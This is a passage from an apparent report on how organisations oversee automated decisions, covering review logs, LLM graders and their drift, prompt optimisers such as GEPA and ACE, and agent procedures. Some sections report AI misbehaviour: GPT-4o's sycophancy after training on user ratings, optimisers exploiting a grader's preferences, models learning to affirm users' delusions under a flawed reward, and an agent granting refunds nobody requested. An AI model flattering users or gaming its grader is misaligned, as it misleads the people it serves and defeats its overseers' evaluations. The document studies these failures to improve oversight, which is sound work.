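Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. A log with only a name, a time and the word "approved" shows that someone clicked a button, but not that they reviewed the decision. Storing the evidence shown to the reviewer with the approval helps, but doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

Suppose software flags a driver for fraud because of 14 cancelled trips, and the driver says his phone was faulty. Two logs of the review might look like this:

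| Log entry | A signature | A review |
|---|---|---|
| Material opened | fraud score and summary | trip records, location data, driver's explanation |
| Reviewer's own view before seeing the score | none | "unclear, ask the driver" |
| Contact with the driver | standard notice after closure | question and reply before closure |
| Reason | "fraud confirmed" | 11 cancellations match phone failures, 3 don't |
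| Authority | reviewer can only confirm or escalate | reviewer can keep the account open |
| Time and workload | 9 seconds, 400th case that day | 12 minutes, 9th case that day |

Several of these entries follow from guidance by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The authority asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and gives the example of a warehouse worker flagged for clocking in late who had been at the dentist. It also describes a recruiter who thinks after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership, but starts to doubt that judgement because software has given the candidate a 9. Recording the recruiter's view before revealing the score would preserve that view. In another example, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. The log should therefore include reviewers' instructions and targets, because a formal power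 to disagree has little effect if reviewers get into trouble for using it.

No single entry proves that a person considered the case, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it and a language model can write a detailed reason for a decision nobody considered. An auditor also needs to look across cases, starting with how often reviewers reverse the software. Suppose they confirmed all 200 account closures in a month. If the software is wrong about 5% of the drivers it flags, around ten innocent drivers lost their accounts and the reviewers cleared none of them. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 drivers was innocent, in which case even perfect reviewers would have reversed nothing.

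The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose can distinguish these possibilities. The company could mix 20 invented files, each with an innocent explanation in the trip records, into the reviewers' normal queue. Reviewers who clear 16 of them are evidently reading the records, and reviewers who clear none are not doing the job the company would describe to a court. But the invented files have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and the company knows only about those somebody has already found.

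## When grading changes the criteria: EvalGen and studies of drift

A company can test its reviewers with planted errors, but they never see most of what a busy AI system produces. At 30 seconds each, grading a million outputs would take a person more than 8,000 hours. An automated grader, usually a language model that applies a rubric, can grade them all. At the prices in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a million calls to a strong grading model cost about $1,560. Organisations therefore have people grade a few dozen or a few hundred outputs, and use those grades to choose or adjust the automated grader for the rest. This works less well when people start grading without knowing what they want, as they often do.

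### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen for choosing automated graders. One of their test tasks was writing product descriptions from Amazon listings and reviews. For a task like this, EvalGen works as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4 reads the prompt that produces the descriptions and proposes criteria, such as a word limit or the absence of negative remarks. A person edits the list and decides whether code or a language model should check each criterion.
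2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A word limit needs only a short program, while negative remarks need a prompt that asks a language model for a verdict.
3. EvalGen runs every candidate on the outputs and discards those that crash.
4. While this runs, the person marks outputs as good or bad and can stop at any time.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the person's grades, and shows how well it matches.

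EvalGen uses two numbers to measure how well the checks match the human grades. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that they reject. Each grade applies to the whole output, so a bad grade doesn't show which criterion the output failed. EvalGen assumes that a good output meets every criterion, so it marks down any check that rejects a good output.

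The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without a person. The second task was extracting facts from 84 doctor–patient conversations without identifying the patient. EvalGen received 16 grades per task, while SPADE received all the available grades.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
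| Bad outputs rejected | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs rejected | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

EvalGen did as well or better with fewer checks, mostly because a person had removed criteria that nobody cared about. But the chosen checks still performed poorly on the product task, missing about 13 of 49 bad descriptions and rejecting about 20 of 51 good ones. The researchers also set the criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so they probably knew the common faults better than an ordinary user would.

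### Criteria that change during grading

Nine people who build products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the sample task, a model read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each.

Grading changed what the participants were looking for. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike", and began to wonder what the hashtag rule should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

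People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading, an effect Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift. EvalGen handled this badly, because users had to finish the process and start again to add a criterion. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades, so the tool was learning from grades the participant no longer agreed with.

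More grading wouldn't have solved every problem. Two participants had the same criterion, "no hashtags", but one wanted the model to leave Nike out if it appeared only as a hashtag, and the other wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants code that checks for the # character, which matched only the second person's grades. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave an average answer of 3.8 out of 7, with answers from 1 to 6.

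The study was small, most participants worked on a task that wasn't their own, and nobody tested whether the revised criteria were better than the original ones. The study also can't show whether criteria settle after a few hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs.

Some of the same researchers later built Attune, a tool that takes its criteria from the cases (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Keeping Score?*). A language model compares pairs of records and gives reasons for preferring one. The software turns those reasons into criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. An expert can correct a score, and the correction overrides the comparisons.

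Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law tried it. Most added or deleted a few criteria early on and then rarely returned to them. They may have had less to discover because the criteria were drawn from the data. But they worked for only 35 to 40 minutes on one set of cases. They also saw the software's criteria before forming their own, so automation bias could explain the result equally well.

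A separate test suggests that a good written standard helps more than a few corrected examples. Without feedback, Attune's severity scores exactly matched clinicians' for 60% of 86 simulated disaster patients. One correct example for each of the four severity levels raised this to 63%, and the official triage rules raised it to 86%.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

EvalGen's users changed their criteria within an hour. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) looked for changes over several weeks. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field, and then seven more, usually about three weeks later. AI had written six ideas in each set. The seventh came from a recent paper by other scientists and was the same both times, which the participants didn't know in advance. They scored each idea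 on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10.

Between the two waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automated grader to the first ratings. A language model scored the ideas on the same eight qualities. A statistical model then adjusted those scores to match the human ratings and found the weights that best predicted the overall rating. On ideas not used in the fitting, the error was 1.86, compared with 15.35 for a version that weighted all eight qualities equally. Equal weights did well in Dawes's comparisons, but he used correlations, which ignore whether all the scores are too high or too low. Part of the gap here may therefore come from the fitted grader getting the scale right.

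For the second wave, the fitted grader chose six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six. Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period. Subtracting each participant's change on that idea leaves the AI ideas 0.16 points worse, with a 95% interval from 0.77 worse to 0.45 better.

The study therefore found no reliable improvement, but it doesn't rule one out. The 0.44-point rise could be chance, since its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. Nearly half of the AI ideas appeared in both waves, which would hide some of any real gain. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the AI ideas that appeared in a single wave, the raw rise was 0.57 and the corrected rise 0.12, which could also be chance. The correction may be too large, because participants had seen the unchanged idea before,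 while most of the second wave's AI ideas were new to them. If familiarity raises ratings, it would have raised the unchanged idea's rating more.

The evidence that single ratings are imprecise is stronger. The two ratings of the unchanged idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One person's rating had to move by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could confidently treat it as a real change of opinion. Yet how much importance participants gave each quality didn't change detectably. They seem to have kept similar priorities while their scores varied, much as Goldberg's psychologists applied their own weights inconsistently.

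### Correcting the pass rate for the grader's mistakes

Even if people never changed their minds, an automated grader would still make mistakes, and these distort the pass rate it reports. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. An organisation can estimate both from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs that people have graded too. The grader passes most of the good outputs and some of the bad ones:

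observed pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Solving for the true pass rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

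Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of outputs. The true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. For 1,000 outputs:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Bad outputs | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The reported rate is only three points too high because the 38 good outputs that fail partly offset the 69 bad ones that pass. The same grader would be further off on a worse system, reporting 62.5% if only half the outputs were good. It also understates improvement, so a true gain of ten points shows up as 6.5. The correction fixes the overall rate but can't identify the 69 bad outputs that passed.

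The corrected figure is also uncertain, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If they were estimated from 100 good and 100 bad outputs, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 83%. Running the grader on another million outputs would not narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human grades.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction breaks down when a grader does little better than guessing. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. Reusing one set of error rates for different systems is also risky. When one model graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one system's answers and only 0.09 for another's, and a comparison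 using shared error rates confidently favoured the wrong system.

The same thing can happen when an organisation revises a single system. Suppose the new version writes more fluently, so its bad outputs are harder to spot and the grader's specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The true pass rate also falls, from 77% to 70%. The grader now passes 81.5% of outputs. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 79%, so the organisation would see a small improvement even though the true pass rate had fallen by seven points.

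People may have little choice but to assume stable error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated error rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments on scientific papers and applied them to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

### Telling a changed system from a changed grader

If the daily pass rate drops, the system may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. Automated graders vary widely in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that their scores on Portuguese and English essays differed from people's by 23 to 189 points on a 1,000-point scale. A difference measured on one rubric or language may not carry over to another. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every language model flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person did, though more capable models tended to do so less.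 Upgrading the grader could therefore change the results even if the outputs stayed the same.

Li's solution is to keep a fixed set of outputs with human scores, called anchors, and have the current grader score them again and again. The outputs and the human scores never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and people's. The method works like this:

1. People score 200 outputs before monitoring begins.
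2. For every five new outputs, the current grader also scores one anchor.
3. The software makes imaginary bets that the gap has changed, starting with $1. If the grader is the same as before, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.
4. Reaching $100 sets off an alarm. Li runs ten of these bets at once, one in each direction for five qualities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.
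5. A separate alarm watches for falling quality in the system's new outputs. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within 300 outputs afterwards, the software attributes the change to the grader.

Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the grader. The software detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each task. The new grader was more lenient, so it could not have triggered the alarm for falling quality. A stricter grading prompt could trigger it, which made for a harder test, and the software attributed that change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers.

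Li also tried what he describes as the usual industry practice of repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Repeating the test causes this, because even 20 independent tests at that rate have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Anchors can't reveal every problem, because an unchanged grader may still do badly on new kinds of cases. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied this with conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. Their software periodically rewrites the grader's prompt using recent human scores. In one test, the tuned grader's error was 58% lower than an untuned grader's until the mix of conversations changed abruptly. Its error was then 12% higher than the untuned grader's, which shows that tuning to past cases can make a grader worse on new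 ones. After further tuning, its error ended 25% lower than the untuned grader's, but this recovery depended on having an immediate human score, assumed to be correct, for every conversation. Few organisations would have that.

People's strictness varies too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers, and keeping at least one reviewer throughout, so that a change of staff doesn't look like a change in the system. It treats each new version of an automated grader as a new reviewer. But if all the reviewers become more lenient together, no one can tell from the grades alone whether the system has improved. The unchanged idea in the Duke study was a way to detect such a shift.

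### Error to remove or learning to keep

All these corrections treat human grades as the truth. If people change their criteria after grading the calibration set, the organisation has measured its grader against a standard it no longer holds. Li acknowledges that anchors have the same weakness and need refreshing. Whether to refresh them depends on why people changed their minds.

*Build an expert judge*, a Google guide on Chrome for Developers, treats instability as a fault to fix before building the grader. Experts write a rubric, grade 30 to 50 outputs with reasons, and revise the rubric until their agreement beyond chance (kappa) reaches at least 0.61. A lone expert instead regrades a random 10% a week later without seeing the earlier grades. That is only three to five outputs, and an expert who changes one grade in ten would still have a 59% chance of repeating all five grades.

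Some evidence supports treating changes in grading as error. The Duke researchers' scores moved while their priorities stayed much the same, which looks more like noise than new insight. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who graded a chatbot over three rounds kept disagreeing, and tended to reward long answers with many references whether or not the references were credible. Adjusting an automated grader to match every such shift would train it to reward padding.

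Shankar and colleagues argue for treating changes in criteria as learning. Teachers often revise a marking scheme when they see a mistake that many students make, and then re-mark the earlier work. Courts also refine their standards as new cases arrive. A person who first sees "#Nike" in the fortieth tweet isn't being inconsistent by adding a rule about hashtags. Holding that person to the old rubric would make the grades more consistent but make the person a worse grader. The Sydney pathologists similarly added exceptions when a new case showed that an old rule was too broad.

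Each reading fits a different kind of change. If someone gives the same output a 6 one week and an 8 the next and can't say why, averaging several ratings is sensible. If someone names a feature missing from the rubric, the organisation should probably keep the new rule and apply it to the old outputs too. A second person can check whether the rule makes sense, since experts can be wrong about their own reasons.

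Relaxed standards are the hardest to judge. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have realised that their first rule was too strict for the task, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. We can't tell which from their grades, but whoever uses the lists could say whether a stray common noun does any harm.

If the organisation accepts the new rule, it should regrade some old outputs before comparing results. Suppose the pass rate was 60% under the old rule, and a new version of the system scores 75% under the new rule. If people regrade the old outputs under the new rule and 74% pass, the rule change accounts for 14 of the 15 points and the new version for one.

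## Revising the procedure from grades: GEPA, ACE and partial expert labels

An organisation that trusts its grades can use them to change the procedure. In the refund example, a grade could lead to four kinds of change, some of which are much easier to check and reverse than others:

| What changes | Example | Inspecting it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | pay refunds up to $60 without review, instead of $50 | read one number and rerun old cases to see whom it affects | restore the old number |
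| Written rule or prompt | "ask for a photo before refunding broken glass" | anyone can read it, but a model may not follow it as a reader expects | delete the sentence |
| Order of steps | check the courier's record before writing to the customer | compare two workflow files | restore the old file, though some cases may be halfway through |
| Model weights | train the agent to prefer replies that customers rate highly | test the model, because nobody can read the lesson in billions of numbers | restore the whole earlier model and lose its other improvements |

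The Sydney pathologists wrote their exceptions by hand. With GEPA and ACE, two methods from 2025, a language model writes the changes.

### GEPA: keeping prompts that are best on some cases

A score of 0 shows that a run failed but not why, so GEPA also uses written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the method, which works like this:

1. GEPA divides the example cases into a feedback set and a comparison set, and scores the starting prompt on the comparison set.
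2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few feedback cases (three in the experiments).
3. A feedback function returns a score and a comment for each case, such as which document the system failed to find.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the record of the runs and the comments, and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same few cases. If the average score improves, it scores the prompt on the whole comparison set and adds it to the pool.
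6. When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the comparison set.

The choice in step 2 matters most. Suppose the pool holds three prompts for answering refund requests:

| Prompt | Lost parcel | Broken lamp | Wrong size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 |

A is best on two cases and B on one, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It never picks C, which isn't best on any case. A method that always revised A would lose what B gets right about wrong sizes. On four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

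In one task, the model answered questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query. GEPA's version specified that the query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. With this and other revised prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the task rose from 38 to 69.

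These are the average scores over six tasks, which also included mathematics, following instructions and protecting private data:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, which trains the weights | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. But GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics (38 against 32), and in a later comparison by other researchers, no prompt fully matched weight training on two of three tasks. Editing text can therefore improve a system with fewer runs than weight training, but it can't replace training on every task.

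Programs supplied the feedback in these experiments, listing the documents still missing, the instructions an answer had not followed, or separate scores for quality and privacy. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA could also use explanations written by human graders, but they didn't test this. The results therefore show what a model can learn from precise, consistent comments, which people often don't give.

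### ACE: small entries in a playbook

GEPA rewrites a prompt as a whole. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, argue that repeated rewriting loses detail, because a model asked to rewrite a long text tends to summarise it. They saw an extreme case with another method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites its own notes as it works. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model had cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

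ACE avoids this by storing a playbook of short, separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the model. One model attempts a task and notes which entries were useful, a second works out lessons from the attempt, and a third drafts new entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by running ACE with and without the small updates. On the standard tasks in AppWorld, where agents work with simulated email, files and other apps, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks without a playbook, 67.3% when a model rewrote the whole playbook, and 76.2% with small updates. Most of the gain therefore depended on preserving the entries.

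The next table gives the main results with DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld scores are averages over standard and harder tasks. FiNER tests labelling items in financial reports, and Formula tests financial calculations.

| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, given correct answers | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, given correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
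| ACE, not given correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

ACE's developers ran the comparison, and ACE's lead over GEPA was smaller on a test of writing database queries, where ACE scored 52.9 and GEPA 52.2. GEPA did better on the harder queries.

The feedback again came from answer keys and programs, not from people grading outputs. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran, so ACE hardly needs the correct answers. FiNER gives no such signal, and without answers the gain almost disappears. When ACE updated its playbook during the FiNER test without answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%, below the level with no playbook. Deliberately harmful advice at every fifth step did less damage, leaving accuracy at 76.1% when correct answers were available.

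Newer methods have improved on GEPA and ACE. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE's. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) filters out tasks whose results are too noisy to learn from, and reports improvements of up to 21.2% over both.

### Corrections written by scientists

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot at Argonne National Laboratory, which runs supercomputers for outside researchers. A program reads the chatbot's log and diagnoses why an answer failed. For example, the documentation may lack the information, or the search may not have found it. Three scientists reviewed the program's diagnoses of 150 answers, corrected the wrong ones and wrote down their reasons, and a fourth settled disagreements. A person then used recurring errors to propose changes to the program's rules or prompts, one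 at a time.

The team accepted three changes and rejected nine. Agreement with the scientists rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers. On the 52 answers set aside for testing, it rose from 35 to 40, which is encouraging but could be chance. Even if only those five diagnoses changed, and each was as likely to get worse as better, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. The researchers also edited a prompt without changing its meaning, and this still altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. A team that judged a change by a handful of cases could easily keep an edit that made no real improvement.

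### Learning from an expert who can only rule an answer out

The scientists at Argonne could give the right diagnosis, but on harder questions there may be no single expert who knows the answer. A heart specialist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial labels.

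Take questions with K options, one of them correct, and suppose the expert rules out one of the wrong options, chosen at random. A correct answer from the system never matches the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it matches with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

share of answers matching the ruled-out option = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1)

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share matching

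If there are four options and 10% of the system's answers match the ruled-out one, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Counting every other answer as correct would give 90%, which is too high because most wrong answers don't match the ruled-out option either.

Yin and colleagues pick an option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. A "yes" gives a full label and a "no" gives a partial one. The choice has to be random because if experts always ruled out the most absurd option, the system would never choose it, and the formula would give even a poor system 100%.

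Partial labels carry less information than full labels, so an organisation needs more of them. In the example, 100 partial labels give a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 88%, compared with 61% to 79% for 100 full labels. Matching the precision of full labels would take 3.9 times as many partial labels, or 71 times as many with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time. The formula also magnifies the effect of experts' mistakes. If 2% of the options experts ruled out were correct, the estimate of 70% would fall to about 66%.

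Yin and colleagues then used partial labels to search for better agent workflows, changing the steps as well as the wording. In the search systems ADAS and AFlow, a language model proposes a workflow, tests it on example cases and uses the score to design the next one. The researchers replaced the usual score, which needs correct answers, with one based on ruled-out options. On difficult science questions, mathematics and medical abstract classification, both systems found workflows that did better than seven designed by hand.

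The result shows that weak labels can guide a search, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers, not specialists, generated the partial labels from known answers, so the labels contained no errors. They also tried both the corrected accuracy and the raw share of answers that avoided the ruled-out option, and reported whichever worked better. The two measures rank workflows identically on the same labels, so any difference must come from chance or from how the search uses the size of the scores.

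### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, which it finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, shows what can go wrong when users' grades change a model's weights. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a model update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

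OpenAI's standard test results looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a bias with the training and was unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

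By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would:

- let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers look good
- add tests for flattery to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts
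- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even small updates and their known limitations

The first change is the most important because it gives the testers' judgement some force. OpenAI's account doesn't show how often the company has since used it.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from ratings even when its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated customer service agent that learned from a memory of past cases and their ratings. After it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The study also describes a service agent that offered refunds nobody had asked for.

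### Held-out cases and different graders

The usual protection against changes that fit only the examples is to test the revised procedure on cases that played no part in revising it. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195, partly with lessons about individual test tasks, including exact file paths and error messages, that are of little use on other tasks. Automated graders can have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that agreed with people on 80% of the cases used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set.

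Held-out cases detect this kind of overfitting but don't prevent it, as *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) points out. They also become less reliable each time someone uses them to make a choice. Jiang and colleagues say they did not use their test answers to choose changes, but they report withdrawing one revision after agreement on the test set fell from 72% to 66%.

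Testing on new cases doesn't help if the grader itself is at fault. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the optimiser exploited the grader's preference for certain terms by making the system begin every explanation with a passage full of them, which would work just as well on held-out cases. A grader with different preferences might catch this. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* suggests using several independent graders but leaves this for future work. The graders also have to differ in what they reward. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that reliable improvement needs evidence independent of the score being raised, whether the optimiser changes weights, prompts or the choice among outputs. OpenAI's user trial didn't provide such independent evidence, but the company's expert testers provided some.

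### Edits that people can read and remove

If an organisation saves every version of a prompt and the grades that led to each edit, it can trace unwanted behaviour to a sentence in the prompt and delete that sentence. Structured overrides such as CHAP's could supply part of that record. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested how well this works when the grades are deliberately flawed. In one task, the score rewarded a model for agreeing with users' delusions, such as the belief that new streetlights were spying on them, but only if the user trusted AI uncritically.

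Both GEPA and weight training led models to exploit the flaw. The prompts that caused this usually described the strategy openly, while the trained models' written reasoning rarely mentioned it. When another model deleted the offending instructions, the bad behaviour became less common and the useful lessons stayed in the prompt. This supports the contrast between prompts and weights, but the deleting model knew which behaviour to look for, and in most runs the researchers had told GEPA to look for exploits, which may have made the prompts more explicit. In rare cases, a prompt also caused the behaviour without any sentence that described it.

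### Approving a change to the procedure

A person can also approve each edit before it takes effect, which takes less time than approving individual cases. Judging Argonne's 12 proposed edits at half an hour each would take six hours, while reading all 2,174 answers in its log at 30 seconds each would take about 18 hours.

The approver needs to see the edit's effects as well as its wording. Before testing a change, Jiang and colleagues list the cases that should improve and others that should stay the same. In a separate experiment, they edited the chatbot's prompt to stop it asking needless questions. It asked fewer, but failed more often to ask for details it needed. The good changes outnumbered the bad by about four to one. Someone who understands the work has to decide whether that is acceptable, based on how much harm a missing question does.

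Approval of this kind has hardly been tested in use. Argonne requires it for changes to the chatbot's documentation, but by November 2026 no approved change had reached the live system. *Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes agents that run experiments on recommendation models and record lessons in playbooks. In interactive mode, the system stops for a person at four points: choosing an idea, reviewing code, starting training and reviewing results. None of these stops is specifically for approving a new playbook entry, and autonomous mode skips all four. The researchers think autonomous mode becomes safer as the playbook matures, which makes the accuracy of the entries more important.

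ACE can propose new entries after every case, and approving each one as it arrives would bring back approval fatigue. The reviewer could instead go through them in a weekly batch that shows which past decisions each entry would have changed.

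## Fixed procedures against free agents: experiments on where structure helps

An organisation can approve edits to a procedure only if it has one. It could instead give an AI agent a goal, such as settling refund requests fairly, and let the agent choose the steps.

One argument for written steps is that, like the loan tables, they are consistent and open to inspection. Another is that the organisation knows where the risky action comes, so it can put a reviewer before it.

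The main argument for a free agent is that it can handle situations the procedure's author didn't foresee, such as the pensioner at the loan desk. It may also improve whenever the organisation switches to a better model, while steps written to make up for an older model's weaknesses could hold the new one back.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long faced the same choice, between rules such as a speed limit of 50 and standards such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before people act, while a court settles what a standard means afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write than standards, but less to apply.

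A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often enough. Suppose a shop spends $2,400 of staff time writing and testing a refund rule that costs almost nothing to apply. If a supervisor would otherwise decide each refund at a cost of $5, the rule pays for itself after 480 refunds. But if an AI agent can apply the standard for 5 cents, the rule needs 48,000 refunds to pay for itself. Cheap agents weaken the argument that rules save effort, so the case for written steps depends more on fewer errors, predictable behaviour and a record to audit.

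Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to comply with a rule because they can easily find out what it requires before they act. An agent told to be "reasonable" may learn what the shop meant only when someone grades its decision.

Kaplow also separates the timing of a decision from its level of detail. A fifth employment entry in the loan scorecard would cover the pensioner and still be a rule. An organisation can fix some steps and leave others open, as BPMN's ad-hoc sub-process allows.

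### Compiling a bank's procedures into programs

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the form of a procedure matters. It used SOPBench, a set of simulated service desks where an agent handles customers' requests under a standard operating procedure. The agent should carry out requests that meet the procedure's conditions and refuse the others. To pass, it has to take the right actions and leave the database in the right state.

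The researchers wrote a compiler, an ordinary program without a language model, that turns the benchmark's formal conditions into step-by-step instructions. For a credit card application, the official text requires that the user exist. The compiled version names the database lookup that checks this and tells the agent to cite the result and to refuse if the check fails. The application step comes only after these instructions.

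Each model worked in three ways:

- **Official text:** the prompt contains the benchmark's own wording of the procedure.
- **Whole program:** the prompt contains the full compiled version.
- **One part at a time:** software keeps track of the agent's place in the compiled version and shows only the current part.

These are the numbers of banking tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive but capable model, passed:

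| Procedure | Requests to carry out (39) | Requests to refuse (86) | All (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 29 | 59 | 88 (70.4%) |
| Whole program | 28 | 80 | 108 (86.4%) |
| One part at a time | 30 | 86 | 116 (92.8%) |

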